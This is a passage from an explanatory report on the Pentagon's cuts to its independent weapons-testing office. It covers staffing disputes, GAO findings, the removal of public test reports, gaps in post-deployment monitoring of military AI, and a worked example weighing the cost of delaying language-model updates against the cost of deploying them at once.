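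News reports disagree about the size of the cut, mostly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, including 12 from the military.

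| What the source counted | Before | Limit in the memorandum | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Occupied civilian posts | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 | 52% |

This explains how the cut could be both "more than half" and "about three-quarters", but not why one source counted 106 civilians and another 82. The higher figure may include people on loan from the military services. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, perhaps because it leaves out units that Hegseth's order abolished.

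The office later recovered to 45 civilian posts. It also had fewer weapons to oversee, since its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. (POGO gives 251 and 152 for the oversight list, possibly because it used lists from different dates.)

Some programmes were removed from the list for reasons other than a lack of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight.

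GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee tests. Staff told its auditors that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The loss of a support contract also interrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result. The staff have an interest in defending their office, but the staffing figures also show the rise in workload.

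Much of the new work may fall outside the office's oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes using a fast-track process called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff worried that the services could use that process to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee such programmes.

The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough funding for the office's director to do the job. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

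### Public access to the results

On 30 July 2026 the test office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO (2026). The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that the Pentagon feared people could use AI to exploit the data.

That concern is reasonable, because individually harmless details can reveal a weakness when somebody combines them, and AI makes it much easier to search thousands of pages for such combinations. But removing the links offers little protection for reports that were public for years. The files were still on the website on 17 August, and POGO has published copies.

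Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded the return of the removed reports in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), though future reports matter more. They pointed out that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted annual report. POGO adds that another law requires the Pentagon to publish the reports it must send to Congress, and thinks the removal probably broke the law.

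Outsiders would know much less about how testers reach their verdicts without these reports. The 2016 report, for example, is the source for the earlier account of the disputes over the P-8A submarine hunter and the unmanned minehunter. A claim about a language model in Maven will be hard to check if the only public information comes from the company that sells the model and the officials who bought it.

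To protect sensitive details, the Pentagon could publish the results but withhold the exact conditions in which the model failed.

### Who checks AI after deployment?

The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Division, which is separate from the operational test office. Its job includes building trust in AI through testing and monitoring. In October 2026 GAO reported that only three of the division's ten authorised posts had been filled by February, and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest while it reorganised.

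The division's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April 2026 the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. This is worrying because a plan to deploy first and correct problems later depends on monitoring. However, some projects were at an early stage, and ten chosen from 378 can't represent the whole department.

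The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

### The case for speed

Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops spent less time with inadequate equipment. He made a similar argument about AI in January 2026, saying that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

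GAO's work supports part of this argument. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, called the Pentagon "alarmingly slow" in delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies often didn't follow good practices, such as involving testers early, and made 13 recommendations. GAO reported that the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. A larger test office would not by itself make testing start earlier.

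Some uses and faults also appear only when a system is in use. The 18th Airborne Corps learned what Maven was good for by using it in repeated exercises. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the department's technology offices together had let his office move much faster.

Supporters of the cuts also argue that the test office duplicated other work, since each service has its own test agency. In his memorandum, Hegseth predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon has not published the calculation, and Warren and Norcross asked who had made it. If the figure is right, the cuts would save $3 billion over ten years, about what newspapers said the Pentagon saved by cancelling the Sergeant York gun in 1985. Preventing one similar mistake each decade could pay for the work that was cut, even before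 adjusting for inflation. The case for the cuts is stronger if the services' own testers would have caught the mistake anyway.

### The case for independent tests

A service's test agency reports to the head of the service that wants the weapon. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said Congress saw the Pentagon's operational test office as an "honest broker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called it a "truth-teller". Both had run large weapons programmes that the office reported on.

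Companies should test their own models, because they know them best and can fix faults quickly. But they choose which results to publish. The contractors in the 1997 missile-defence test, for example, left out their software's late mistakes. A language-model company could leave out its model's weaknesses without being dishonest, by reporting an average over tasks at which the model happens to excel.

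Finding no faults after the cuts would be weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because fewer people are now looking for them. Faults in a language model can be particularly easy to miss. A soldier will notice a jammed rifle but may not notice that a fluent summary has left out a date.

### What does a delay cost?

An invented example shows when it is better to wait. Suppose crews handle 500 cases a day. Nine in ten updates produce 2 more right answers per 100 cases, and the other one in ten produces 10 fewer. The table compares four policies over the 60 days a full trial would take.

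| Policy | Expected gain in right answers |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version until the full trial ends | 0 |
| Deploy at once, with no monitoring | 240 |
| Retest for a week, then deploy if it passes | 477 |
| Deploy at once, and withdraw a bad version after a week | 505 |

For example, deploying immediately gives a 90% chance of gaining 600 right answers and a 10% chance of losing 3,000, so the expected gain is 540 − 300 = 240 right answers.

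On these figures, a full trial before every update is the worst policy. Deploying at once with good monitoring is slightly better than a week's retest, which is the best argument for learning through use, but it exposes real operations to a bad version for a week. The retest would be better if the bad version's mistakes were twice as serious as those the good updates prevent, or if monitoring took a month to detect the problem.

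The right policy therefore depends on the task. A commander might reasonably use a new model immediately to draft supply requests but require a retest before using it to summarise files on possible targets.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

The Pentagon could measure what independent testing adds by having independent testers retest each of the next ten updates to Maven's language model while normal deployment goes ahead. The testers would record how long each retest took and which serious faults they found that the company and the units had missed. If they found several, the case for a compulsory retest would be strong. Finding none would weaken the case, but even if about one update in four had such a fault, there would be roughly a 5% chance that ten in a row had none (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

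A similar experiment could help Congress decide whether the test office should oversee more fast-track programmes. About 95 were outside its oversight in February 2026. The Pentagon could randomly choose 20 for independent review and leave the rest to their services' own testers. After a year in service, an outside team would inspect weapons from both groups equally closely, since counting only reported faults would make the less-tested group look better than it was. The team would also compare costs and delivery dates to see how much time and money the extra reviews took.
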